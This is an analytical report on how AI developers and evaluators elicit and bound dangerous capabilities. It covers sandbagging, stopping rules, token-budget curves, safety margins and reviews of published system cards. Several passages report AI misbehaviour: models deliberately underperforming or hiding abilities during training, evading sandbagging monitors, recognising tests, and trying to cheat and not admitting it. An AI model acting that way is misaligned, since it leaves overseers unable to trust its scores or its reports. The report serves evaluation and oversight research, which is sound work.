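The second claim depends on people who can recognize good work. When a grader can't tell the model's best plan for a laboratory experiment from a mediocre one, both get the same reward and the model loses nothing by holding back. Training on human demonstrations has a similar limit, since it doesn't reward a model for doing better than the people it learns from. People can compensate by taking longer, for example by spending a week checking what the model did in five minutes. Even in hacking, where software can check the result,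 a pass mark doesn't distinguish a model that barely succeeded from one that could have done much more.

The third claim has the most experimental support. Redwood Research argues that "do not sandbag" is a simple lesson, like "do not refuse", so a few examples should be enough to teach it. The password experiments and the auditing game fit that prediction. But rare sandbagging could survive training, and it could affect a task that matters for safety. If a model deliberately fails three of 1,000 training tasks, correcting all three would raise its average score by only 0.3 percentage points, which is a weak training signal.

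Reinforcement learning can miss hidden abilities because it can only reward what the model tries. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) built test models that kept their abilities hidden during reinforcement learning, but supervised training on correct examples quickly restored them. An evaluator who uses reinforcement learning can therefore suggest specific approaches to the model, check that it follows them, and supply worked examples when the results are suspiciously poor.

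Some abilities may also be impractical to train directly. A future model might be able to learn on the job over a month, even though its developer had trained it only on tasks lasting a few days. Redwood Research points out that the developer might have no way to train the model on month-long learning, and so no way to penalize it for hiding that ability.

An evaluator can avoid the whole chain by showing that sandbagging is unlikely. Signs of this would be scores that rise smoothly from one model to the next and a normal pattern of results, with more failures on harder questions. If a model deliberately underperforms on only a few tasks, the gap may stand out, and if it does so on many, its developer will notice that it is weak and train it to do better. This approach helps less with abilities that nobody knows how to predict.

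The simplest evidence against sandbagging would be that the model isn't clever enough to do it. Redwood Research thought this was true of the models available when it wrote its essay, but by late 2026 it was no longer a safe assumption.

### Whether current models recognize tests and hold back

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, when instructed to sandbag, the model could evade monitors designed to detect sandbagging. Its written reasoning also gives those monitors less information than before. The AI Security Institute's tests of Astra suggest that the length of task it can do without writing any reasoning may have grown about tenfold. These findings concern what the model can do and don't show that it sandbags without being told to.

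Apollo Research, which looks for deception in AI models, found more evidence that models recognize tests when it examined Astra in six simulated situations. At one high reasoning setting, Astra wrote that it might be in a test in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra did so in 50.6%. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior it saw weren't substantial evidence about how Astra behaves elsewhere.

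More realistic tests reduce the problem but don't remove it. When OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 of its employees' past coding tasks with simulated tools, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of them and its predecessor's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original work. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use. Anthropic had so far found modest effects on its behavior.

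These percentages include only what the models wrote down, and a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. Researchers can measure the ability to recognize tests more directly by giving a model transcripts and asking which ones come from tests. The result may depend on the question's wording and the transcripts chosen, so *EvalDetectBench* (2026) lets researchers vary both.

A model that recognizes a test may also try harder or cheat, so its score can be too high instead of too low. The AI Security Institute found that every model it checked for cheating tried to cheat, and that the models often didn't mention this in their reasoning or admit it when asked.

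There is much less evidence that models hold back without being instructed to. Meinke and colleagues found in 2024 that some leading models underperformed strategically in scenarios the researchers had constructed. More recently, Anthropic said that its monitoring of Claude Mythos 5.1 had found no sandbagging, and the AI Security Institute found no cases of Astra sabotaging safety research without being prompted to. These recent findings are only mildly reassuring, because OpenAI's own tests showed that a capable model can sandbag without its monitors noticing.

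Evaluators can test directly for deliberate underperformance by giving a model the same tasks in two forms. *Propensities Please* does this with data-analysis questions. One version includes a note describing them as part of a test for dangerous capabilities, and the other includes nothing to suggest a test. The hacking model, for example, might solve 24 exercises when the instructions called them a safety test and 31 when they looked like routine security work. If the gap persisted over repeated runs and the evaluator had ruled out refusals, there would be good reason to think the model was holding back. Equal scores would be weaker evidence that the model was trying its best, because it might have recognized the disguised exercises as a test too.

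## Deciding when to stop and how much margin to add

Even after dealing with refusals, faulty software and possible sandbagging, an evaluator can always try another prompt or a larger budget. The hypothetical developer's second team raised the hacking score from 35% to 60% and could have kept going, so the meaning of the final score depends on why the team stopped.

### When the estimate is precise

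A model can give different answers to the same question, so evaluators repeat each task and average the results. They usually fix the number of repetitions beforehand. In August 2026, AISI released optstop, a free tool that determines during the test when more repetitions would hardly change the score.

AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes a tool that repeatedly calculates a credible interval, the range that probably contains the model's true success rate. It stops the runs when the interval is narrower than a width the evaluator chose, such as five percentage points, or when further runs no longer narrow it. It does this for single tasks and for groups of tasks, so a task with consistent results gets fewer repetitions than an unpredictable one.

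Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, tested the optstop tool in nine settings, each with about 200 tasks repeated ten times. Every test ran to the end, and Pilditch then checked where optstop would have stopped it. Stopping there would have saved 57% to 97% of the runs. The resulting scores differed from the full results by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 at most.

A score can be precise for one set-up and still be far below what the model can do. Some of Pilditch's tests gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same writing tasks with limits of 50, 500 and 5,000 tokens per answer. The 97% saving came with the 50-token limit, where Optstop needed only 54 of the 2,000 planned runs to measure the score precisely. That score was low because the model had to stop after a few dozen words, although it is a good writer.

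Stopping early is riskiest when successes are rare. If a model breaks into a network in 1% of attempts, there is a 37% chance that 100 attempts will all fail. An evaluator needs about 300 failures in a row to be 95% confident that the success rate is below 1%. Optstop therefore requires more data when the estimated rate is below 1%. Pilditch's main experiment didn't use this safeguard, because the lowest score was about 5%, but a separate test covered it.

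The precision an evaluator needs also depends on the decision. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues) proposes different stopping rules for ranking models, choosing a model and checking progress during development. A threshold often requires less precision than a ranking. If the threshold is 50% and a model has succeeded in 80 of its first 100 attempts, it doesn't matter whether the true rate is 75% or 85%.

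### When the curve stops rising

To find out whether a score is near the model's limit, an evaluator has to increase the effort and see whether the score rises. Evaluators usually do this by raising the token budget until performance levels off. The philosopher Toby Ord learned from METR that it runs its agents until performance has plateaued and doesn't worry much about using too much compute. METR wants its headline time horizons to show the best performance a model can reach, regardless of cost.

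"Flat" needs a definition. McFadyen and colleagues compare the score at the full budget with the score at half of it, and convert the difference into a gain per tenfold increase in tokens:

gain per tenfold increase = (score at full budget − score at half budget) ÷ log₁₀(2)

They treat a curve as flat if the score rises by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. A model that scores 59.8% with five million tokens and 60% with ten million has leveled off, because gaining 0.2 points from a doubling is equivalent to gaining about 0.7 points from a tenfold increase (0.2 / log₁₀(2)). If it had scored 59.5% with five million, it would still be rising, at about 1.7 points per tenfold increase.

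Small tests can't support such a fine distinction. Each FrontierMath curve came from 12 problems with five attempts each. A single success in the second half of the budget would add 1.7 points to the score, which is equivalent to 5.5 points per tenfold increase in budget, so one attempt out of 60 could change the verdict. McFadyen and colleagues use the rule only to describe their results. For a safety decision, an evaluator should run more attempts and check that the curve stays flat over a wider range than one doubling.

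A plateau can also disappear when the set-up changes. On Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Opus 4's performance leveled off without feedback, but was still improving at five million tokens when the scaffold marked each answer right or wrong.

Evaluators can check how failed attempts ended to judge whether a larger budget would help. When the scaffold stopped each attempt at the first correct answer, 99% of the failures on SWE-Bench Pro ended because the model kept submitting the same answer. On TerminalBench, 39% of the failures ran out of tokens. A larger budget might let some of those attempts succeed, but the failures on SWE-Bench Pro would probably need a different approach.

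The AI Security Institute is working on a related rule, the "minimum informative budget", based on whether a model's reach, meaning the hardest tasks it can solve, has stopped rising with more compute. Reach can stop rising before the average score does. Suppose a model solves the same 24 of 40 exercises with 20 million tokens and with 40 million, but its success rate on each of them rises from three in five attempts to four in five. Its average score rises from 36% to 48%, while its reach stays the same.

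Reach is the better measure for most misuse thresholds, because an attacker can usually try again. But neither reach nor the average is informative if the model can already do every task in the test, or if the hardest tasks need far more tokens than the evaluation allows. On Epoch AI's MirrorCode, where models rebuild existing programs from scratch, one recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress that earlier models couldn't.

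### When each success costs least

The security company Irregular proposed measuring cost per success, which is the money spent on all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. It should be high with a very small budget, because almost every attempt fails, and fall as the budget grows. Eventually it should rise again, because the extra tokens go to attempts in which the model has already made a fatal mistake. AISI and Irregular found this pattern on their difficult hacking tasks, and AISI suggests that evaluators look for the budget with the lowest cost per success to avoid overspending.

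The bottom of the dip is the budget at which an attacker would pay least per success, which helps in judging whether an attack is affordable. This budget can be far below the one at which the model is most capable.

AISI's example of a model that solves 5% of tasks with two million tokens and 30% with 50 million can illustrate this. The model gains about 18 percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. The table assumes that this trend continues, that a million tokens cost $0.20, that every attempt uses its whole budget, and that the threshold for stronger safeguards is 40%. All the figures are illustrative.

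| Tokens per attempt | Success rate | Cost per attempt | Cost per success | Reaches 40%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 5% | $0.40 | $8 | No |
| 3 million | 8% | $0.60 | $7 | No |
| 50 million | 30% | $10 | $33 | No |
| 180 million | 40% | $36 | $90 | Yes, just |
| 500 million | 48% | $100 | $209 | Yes |

The cost per success is lowest at about three million tokens per attempt, where the model succeeds 8% of the time. An evaluator who stopped there would report that rate and see little danger. At 50 million tokens, the model would still be ten points below the 40% threshold. But the trend reaches the threshold at about 180 million tokens, or $36 per attempt, which an amateur could afford.

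The evaluator should calculate cost per success separately for each task, or at least for tasks of similar difficulty, because an average success rate doesn't show whether repeated attempts help. In the table, $10 buys an attacker either one attempt with 50 million tokens, which has a 30% chance of success, or 25 attempts with two million tokens each, which succeed 5% of the time on average. If every short attempt had an independent 5% chance, at least one of the 25 would succeed 72% of the time. But an average of 5% could also mean that the model always solves one task in 20 and never solves the others, in which case the 24 extra attempts are useless.

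The example also shows why precision is a poor reason to stop when the question is about a ceiling. Suppose the 30% came from 200 independent attempts costing $2,000. The true rate at that budget is probably between 24% and 36%. With another $6,000, the developer could make 600 more attempts at 50 million tokens and narrow the range to 27–33%, which would make the model look even more safely below the threshold. Or the developer could spend the $6,000 on 60 attempts at 500 million tokens. If 29 of them succeeded, the range would be about 36–61%, which is much less precise but far more useful for estimating the ceiling.

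### When a second team can't do better

None of these rules accounts for methods the evaluator never tried. METR's 2024 guidelines therefore recommend having a second team try to beat the first team's score. If the second team fails, the first probably didn't miss anything obvious.

How much that failure proves depends on the second team. A failure after two days of work by junior staff proves very little. Two expert teams may also miss the same thing, because they have read the same papers and use the same software. The second team should have at least as much time and money as the first, some different expertise, and a chance to build its own scaffold before it sees the existing one.

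If the second team raises the score, the increase directly measures part of the elicitation gap. A developer that repeated this check on ten models and found that second teams added between 2 and 12 points would have evidence for how large its safety margin should be.

### Projecting from cheaper runs

A test with 500 million tokens per attempt costs ten times as much as one with 50 million, so evaluators would like to predict the larger test's result from smaller tests. The simplest way is to extend the line through the smaller tests' scores, as in the table. Noam Brown has proposed projecting scores to larger budgets, but warns about very long tasks.

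Long tasks are difficult to project because a model may show no success at all until the budget is large. No model finished The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, with fewer than 30 million tokens. Its completion rate would have been zero at one, five and 20 million tokens, and extrapolating from those results would have predicted zero at larger budgets too. Counting partial progress helps, such as the number of steps the model completed. Long tasks are also slow to run. If an agent needs a month of consecutive work, the developer can't finish the test in a day by renting 30 times as many computers.

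A projection can also be too high. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that performance leveled off past some number of tokens in every release period it examined. If the model in the table leveled off at 100 million tokens, its score would stop at about 35% and never reach the threshold.

Evaluators can test a projection without new runs, because each long attempt also shows what the model had achieved at smaller budgets. For example, they can predict the score at 50 million tokens using only the results up to 10 million, then compare the prediction with the real score. If the prediction is wrong by six points over that fivefold increase, a projection to ten times the largest budget needs a margin of at least six points, and probably more.

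An older model's curve is a poor substitute for such a check. The AI Security Institute found that newer models generally gain more from extra compute, yet do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks. The institute is developing ways to forecast high-budget results, but whether lower-budget runs can predict them is still on its list of open questions. For now, projections are most useful for deciding which high-budget runs to do. A projected score above the threshold is a good reason to run the larger test, but one slightly below it isn't enough to clear the model.

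### Setting the safety margin

A safety margin has to cover chance variation in the test results, larger budgets than the evaluator had, and better methods that may appear before the next test. Some of these are easier to calculate than others.

Statistical uncertainty is the easiest to account for, though the intervals can be too narrow. In one simulation of pass/fail tests, Pilditch found that intervals that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. If an interval's upper limit is just below a threshold, the evaluator should therefore treat the model as having reached the threshold.

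A fixed margin for larger budgets, such as ten points, is simple but covers very different amounts of extra effort on different tests. On the illustrative curve, ten points cover an attacker who uses 3.6 times as many tokens as the evaluator. On SWE-Bench Pro, raising the budget from 16 million tokens to 30 million added only 0.3 points. If gains per doubling continued at that rate, ten points would cover a budget more than a billion times as large. It makes more sense to decide first how much extra effort the margin should cover, then use the measured curve to convert that into points.

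The amount of extra effort needed depends partly on how fast prices fall. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of performance is falling faster for AI than for any other transformative technology in history. The cost of running a particular model probably falls more slowly, so suppose it halves every year. If the developer in the example tests again after six months, an attacker spending $10 per attempt will be able to buy 1.4 times as many tokens by then. That adds less than three points to the 30% score, and the model stays below the 40% threshold. If the developer publishes the weights and wants the result to hold for three years, the attacker will be able to buy eight times as many tokens. That adds 16 points and brings the score to 46%, so the same test result would require stronger safeguards.

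The margin should also allow for better prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning. Past score gains by second teams are one guide to how much to add, but they cover only methods that existed at the time. Adding the worst case for every source of error would make the margin too large, since the worst cases probably won't all happen together. The evaluator also shouldn't add an allowance for compute that the test already included. The developer should choose the margin before seeing the score. Otherwise it can pick one that keeps the model below the threshold.

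### Whether anyone can bound methods that don't exist yet

Evaluators disagree about whether a margin can ever account for methods that nobody has discovered. This is part of a wider debate about the "evals gap", the shortage of tests good enough for the decisions that governments and developers base on them.

Skeptics doubt that such a bound is possible even in principle. To establish that a model will never be able to do something, whatever people later invent, an evaluator would need a nearly complete theory of how models work, which testing from the outside can't provide. Skeptics suspect that people believe in reliable upper bounds mainly because safety policies depend on them. They expect that even with much better tests, experts will still be making an informed guess from the trends.

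Their opponents mostly concede that a guarantee is out of reach, but think that a forecast would be enough. An evaluator could record the money, staff time and compute that went into a test, then estimate a range for the score that 10, 100 or 1,000 times as much would produce, allowing for progress in methods. If the top of the 95% range crossed the threshold, the developer would add safeguards. Over several years, evaluators could check how often actual scores had fallen within their ranges and widen the ranges if necessary.

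Some researchers think data can settle the disagreement. If scores rise in a regular pattern as elicitation improves, forecasts should work. Otherwise, developers would have a reason to be more cautious.

The forecasters have the better case for models that a developer can retest and withdraw, because the developer can notice and correct a wrong forecast. But forecasts depend on a history of similar improvements, and the most important discoveries may be too rare to provide one. A forecaster who had only seen people reword direct questions would probably not have predicted how much step-by-step reasoning would help. Evaluators also have no agreed unit for measuring how hard they tried, and a small team with a few weeks can't easily represent everyone who will use a model after release. Users have often bypassed a new model's safeguards within hours or days of release, even though its developer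 had tested those safeguards.

The skeptics' argument is much stronger for open weights, because the forecast has to cover every later discovery and a single large mistake can't be undone. A developer who publishes weights based on a 95% range is accepting a one-in-20 chance of a result outside it, even if the forecast is perfectly calibrated. Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad the harm would be.

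### What high-effort testing costs

The cost of a serious evaluation varies widely. According to Hugging Face, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks, or less than $2 per attempt. A single run of the GAIA benchmark with a leading model can cost $2,829, before any discount for text the model has already processed. Exgentic spent $22,000 comparing agent setups and found a 33-fold difference in cost on identical tasks.

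At the illustrative price of $0.20 per million tokens, five attempts at each of 40 exercises would cost $2,000 with 50 million tokens per attempt and $20,000 with 500 million. Both amounts are small for a leading developer, but an academic group might be able to afford only the $2,000 run. Neither includes the salaries of the people who improve the scaffold, read the transcripts and repair broken tasks. METR usually needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model's time horizon, and a second team of the same size would roughly double the staff time.

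Spending less on precision can help pay for larger token budgets. In Pilditch's pass/fail tests, optstop cut the number of runs by 73% on average. With the same saving, a developer could use 3.7 times as many tokens in each remaining run at no extra cost. In the illustrative example, this would raise the budget from 50 million tokens to about 187 million, just enough to move the model past the 40% threshold. The saving would probably be smaller in practice, because Pilditch repeated each task ten times and evaluators seldom repeat expensive agent tasks that often.

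## Judging whether a published evaluation tried hard enough

Most people who rely on a capability evaluation know it only from a published score and a conclusion about risk, usually in a system card. They can't rerun the test because they don't have the unrestricted model. But they can still compare the write-up with what the developer promised to do and with what outsiders could check.

### What the rules ask for

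The EU's code of practice has the most detailed wording. Signatories commit to state-of-the-art elicitation that at least matches what the relevant misuse actors could do and how people are expected to use the model. This is narrower than the glossary's definition of elicitation, which seems to require maximum effort. A developer can therefore stop well short of the maximum if it is worried about a lone amateur, but not if it is worried about a state.

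The companies' own frameworks mostly follow the same idea. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI commits to approximating what the adversary in its threat model could get out of the model. That means testing with the most capable settings, a version that hardly ever refuses and the best available scaffolds, with fine-tuning if OpenAI plans to publish the weights. Anthropic's October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy called for enough resources to extrapolate to what realistic attackers could do, and for testing without the safety training that could hide an ability. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework describes adding scaffolds and other aids so that the tests also cover the systems people are likely to build, which could be less capable than what a determined attacker would build.

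None of these documents requires a developer to continue elicitation until extra effort stops improving results. They match the effort to that expected of an attacker, whom the developer has usually barely described.

American state law leaves the amount of elicitation effort to the developer. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that also covers models they use only internally. A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear. A framework that promises only "appropriate" elicitation commits the developer to little that it could violate. At the federal level, NIST's draft guidance on automated evaluations gives advice but does not require a particular level of effort.

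The thresholds also change. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), the company had updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons since its previous report. A "below the threshold" result from this year is comparable with one from last year only if the threshold is the same.

### How the frameworks scored

In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, which had rated developers' safety policies before, graded 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. They drew the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published all 780 scores, each with the passage that supported it, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

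The SaferAI study gave Anthropic the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%, with a median of 18%. The researchers acknowledge that low scores may be natural at this stage, and it may be unfair to hold a young industry to the standards of nuclear power. But unfamiliarity with nuclear engineering explains only part of the shortfall, because the researchers calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it adopted the best practice that any of the 12 already had on each criterion.

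One criterion is whether a company justifies its elicitation as comprehensive enough to match potential attackers. Microsoft scored 75% on it, though its policy never specifies the attackers' resources, so a framework can do fairly well while containing little. The researchers graded whether companies made commitments, not how good those commitments were or whether anyone kept them. A careless evaluator with a well-written framework would therefore outscore a careful one with a vague framework.

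The study is more useful for finding escape clauses. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, including pausing development. Several had weakened commitments between versions without explaining why. Seven of the 12 scored zero for involving internal auditors, so their frameworks don't assign anyone to check whether the evaluation team tried hard enough.

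### A new budget for an old model

Brown criticizes the frameworks for often ignoring test-time compute. His example is Google's release of Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode that lets Gemini 3 reason for much longer before answering. A framework that calls for new tests only when a developer trains a new model can leave a release like this untested, because the main change is the amount of compute.

Developers can reply that they have already tested the underlying model. OpenAI mostly takes this position on GPT-5.5 Pro, using GPT-5.5's safety results as a proxy. Repeating every test for every setting would also cost a lot, and users could already get some of the same benefit by running the ordinary model many times.

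The last point counts against the developers, because if users could already buy as much compute as the new mode uses, the original evaluation should have included it. Whether the ordinary model is a good enough proxy for the new mode depends on the compute budget in the first round of tests. If that budget was at least as large as what the new mode uses, the tests probably covered most of the difference. A small budget doesn't, and the AI Security Institute's hacking tests show how much an evaluation could miss as a result.

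Testing only at the highest effort setting can also understate what a model can do. Anthropic corrected its June 2026 system card because Claude Fable 5 had done best on Vending-Bench, a simulated business, at "high" effort rather than "max." The Claude Mythos 5.1 system card reports a test of whether the model could carry out hidden tasks without a monitor noticing. The model succeeded 22% of the time with its reasoning mode off and 13.9% with it on. Readers can learn little from either figure unless the write-up states the setting.

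### What METR could and couldn't test in 2026

An outside evaluator can check what readers can't, if it has enough time, access and difficult tasks. METR ran short of all three at various points in 2026.

In June, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping for a quick upper bound on the model's abilities. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests, and METR couldn't establish the bound. Better elicitation wouldn't have helped, because the test was too easy. METR said it would need more hard tasks to set a bound by testing alone. It still judged the model unlikely to be able to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because of earlier trends and a little extra evidence from Anthropic.

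For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access through the API, with the model's reasoning visible. It ran three of its own tests but relied mainly on background trends and information from Anthropic, which included scores on 212 benchmarks, an interview with a staff member and answers to a questionnaire. METR also used a source it couldn't disclose to become more confident about the upper bound, so readers can't check part of the evidence for the most important claim.

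In METR's own tests, Mythos 5.1 did markedly better than earlier public Claude models on Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a machine-learning contest with a clear score, but it was still below expert level on an open-ended research task and a test of conceptual arguments. METR thought Anthropic might have trained its models on tasks similar to the Speedrun. METR also suspects that real AI research depends more than most evaluations do on the kind of judgment the other two tests required. If so, a model can score very well on the tasks that are easiest to grade and still be far from replacing researchers.

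Anthropic says in the system card's executive summary that METR's findings were "consistent with" its own assessment of low risk from automated AI research. That's accurate, but a hurried reader could easily mistake it for certification. METR says it did not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. METR (2026) gave the same warning about its tests of Claude Opus 5.5, which used five tasks over another ten business days.

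The evaluation of Mythos 5.2 had a different limitation. METR published its summary on November 9, but the observations dated from September 23 and concerned an early snapshot, a version of the model saved during development. METR thought, with some uncertainty, that the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. METR was not paid for this work. It wrote the first draft of the summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final version.

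Even these limited checks don't cover every model. METR warns on its time-horizon page that it may skip some releases because its capacity is limited, so a missing METR score isn't evidence about a model either way.

### Two reviews of the same risk report

METR also reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, with very different access for each. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report. They call the review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither.

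Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low. They agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the safeguards or the alignment training. Their conclusion therefore depends heavily on capability evaluations. If a model can do more than its tests showed, the main reason for reassurance gets weaker, and Anthropic lists the possibility that its models have stronger covert capabilities than it believes among the limitations of its risk assessment.

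For the second review, Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive internal data. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

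*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a METR estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to three. Anthropic had two reasons for concluding that Mythos 5.1 was below the threshold, one of which was that it saw no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. Mowshowitz rejects Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 is also below the threshold.

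He has a good case, because an estimate of 1.9 with a plausible range up to three is too close to two for the difference to count as a safety margin. METR's agreement that the risk was low doesn't settle the matter, since an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. Anthropic could argue that the acceleration wasn't sustained or that AI didn't cause all of it. Readers would need the internal measures to judge that argument, but Anthropic says it redacted many of them from the public report as sensitive.

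### What academic papers leave out

Developers at least test their latest models. Academic papers often test old ones, then draw conclusions about AI in general.

For *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor searched a research database for papers about language models dated January 2022 to April 2026. Of the 112,303 candidates they found, 18,574 evaluated a model. Where possible, they compared each tested model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, with that of the best model publicly available at the time of the test.

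The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind. That is about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.5, and the gap was growing by about four points a year. The 10.45 figure is rough because most papers don't say when the researchers ran the tests, so the audit had to estimate the date. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model on the index, the median model was still behind, but by only 3.52 points, though these papers may simply be better than average.

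The findings about missing details don't depend on estimated dates. Among papers on models with a reasoning mode, only 21.2% stated in the full text whether the mode was on, and 2.2% did so in the abstract. About 52.5% of abstracts stated conclusions about "AI" rather than about particular models. A doctor who reads that AI fails at diagnosis may have no way to learn that the researchers tested a small, cheap model with one plain prompt and no web search.

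Small shortfalls in elicitation can compound. Suppose a test has nine settings, each of which preserves 95% of the model's best performance. If the effects are independent, the test shows 0.95⁹, or 63%, of what the model can do. At 90% each, it shows 39%. Gringras and Salahshoor offer this as an illustration and note that real settings interact. For example, a large token budget might make up for a poor scaffold.

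Gringras and Salahshoor didn't rerun any of the evaluations in their audit, so they can't establish that better models or settings would have changed a paper's conclusion. Some negative results would surely hold up, but a reader can't tell which ones without the missing details. Gringras and Salahshoor therefore propose VERSIO-AI, a 13-item reporting checklist. They want journals to enforce it and funders to pay for access to better models.

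### A reader's checklist

The questions below cover the choices that most often change a score. The right-hand column applies them to the biological and chemical tests in Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1.

| Item | What to ask | Mythos 5.1, biology and chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Is the tested model the released one? | Partly. People tested an earlier snapshot, while some automated tests used the final one |
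| Refusals | Did the evaluator remove them and count any that remained? | Mostly removed; no count of those that remained |
| Scaffold | Which tools and prompts did the model have, and did anyone try to improve them? | Web search, research tools and programming software; few details of attempts at improvement |
| Budget | How many tokens, hours or dollars per attempt? | One or two million tokens in the tests related to novel weapons |
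| Attempts | How many, and is the score the average or the best? | Eight per model in each condition, with individual runs plotted |
| Fine-tuning | Did anyone train the model on the dangerous task? | None described |
| Shape of the curve | Was the score still rising at the largest budget? | No curve |
| Margin | How far below the threshold is the result, and who chose the margin? | No numerical margin for novel weapons |

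How much the gaps matter depends on which conclusion the reader wants to check. Anthropic has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whom even a well-resourced team would need to develop a new one.

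The checklist hardly matters for CB-1. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable, and the company applied the CB-1 safeguards. More elicitation could only have raised those scores. The checklist matters more for CB-2, because Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of that threshold, and the conclusion could be wrong if the tests missed any ability.

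#### Version and refusals

The card is confusing about which model Anthropic tested. It first says that all the evaluations in the section used the final snapshot of Mythos 5.1. Two pages later, it says that Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only snapshot for the red teaming and several automated scores, because those tests tended to trigger refusals.

Using a helpful-only model is good practice, but this one still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of tasks. Anthropic also suspects that the weaknesses its testers found, such as poor judgment and a lack of new ideas, were somewhat worse in this version than in the released model. Those weaknesses are its main reasons for ruling out CB-2. Anthropic says it saw similar problems in the released model and that the mismatch modestly reduced its confidence. That description seems fair, but readers have no measurement of the difference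 between the two versions.

#### Scaffold and testers

Anthropic reports that better scaffolds and prompts partly fixed the model's failures, but that the gaps in ideas and knowledge remained "even with persistent effort." This is the section's most important sentence about elicitation, and it needs more detail, because "persistent effort" could mean a week of rewriting prompts or several months of work by a large team.

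Even changes to the testing software can reverse the ranking of two models. When Anthropic updated its multimodal virology exam to support newer reasoning settings, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59. Anthropic doesn't consider the differences meaningful, and it is probably right, since both models scored far above the experts' average of 0.221.

The results also varied a lot between testers. Two chemistry experts rated the help they got from Mythos 5.1 as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, but a third rated it zero, meaning it was no more useful than textbooks or a simple web search. With so few testers, it's hard to know whether they had different standards, chose different problems or differed in their skill with the model. A safety evaluation should give the most weight to the testers who got the most out of the model, provided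 that their results hold up.

One exercise compared specialists with non-specialists more directly. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defense against an engineered crop disease. The two teams with plant disease specialists did slightly better overall, but graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best team without a specialist beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic accepts that the generalists largely overcame the gap in expertise, although the specialists still noticed technical problems that the model missed. An exercise with five teams and a defensive task can't show that a model could replace a weapons expert. Still, its result is less consistent with the CB-2 decision than the red-team ratings are.

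#### Budget, attempts and the missing curve

In one automated test related to CB-2, the model studied measurements of RNA sequences, predicted the scores of new sequences and designed better ones. Each attempt was limited to one million tokens and two hours of tool use. These limits make sense for a comparison with the 57 human participants, who were told to spend no more than two to three hours, but much less sense for estimating the most a well-resourced team could do.

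Anthropic's benchmarks for this test use the average of eight attempts. Mythos 5.1's average beat the 90th percentile of human participants at prediction, and one attempt beat the best human. Someone misusing the model could identify that attempt by holding back some of the measurements and checking the predictions against them, so reporting the individual runs was right.

In a second version of the test, Mythos 5.1 had two million tokens, 24 hours and eight graded reports from an earlier model's attempts, and it improved on every measure. This suggests that the first version didn't reach the model's limit, but Anthropic changed the time, the tokens and the information together, so nobody can tell which of them helped. Running the first version again with two, five and ten million tokens would have produced a usable curve of performance against tokens.

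The hacking section of the same card is easier to assess. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in exploiting known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and Anthropic reports a limit of 300 turns and five trials for each of 41 flaws. In one version of the test, an attempt ended when the model stopped, and in the other, the scaffold told the model to keep trying if it gave up early. Comparing the two shows how much of the model's failure came from quitting, but results at only one turn limit can't show what the model would do with more turns.

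#### Fine-tuning and margin

Anthropic doesn't describe any fine-tuning on the dangerous tasks. Leaving it out is reasonable when the attackers can only use the model through Anthropic's servers, but it doesn't test for a state that steals the weights, which is the sort of well-resourced group CB-2 covers.

Anthropic also didn't state a score at which Mythos 5.1 would have crossed CB-2. It left itself an informal margin by giving the model stricter biological safeguards than it gave weaker models such as Opus 5. The stricter safeguards reduce the harm if the conclusion is wrong, but they don't help readers judge how close the model came to crossing CB-2.

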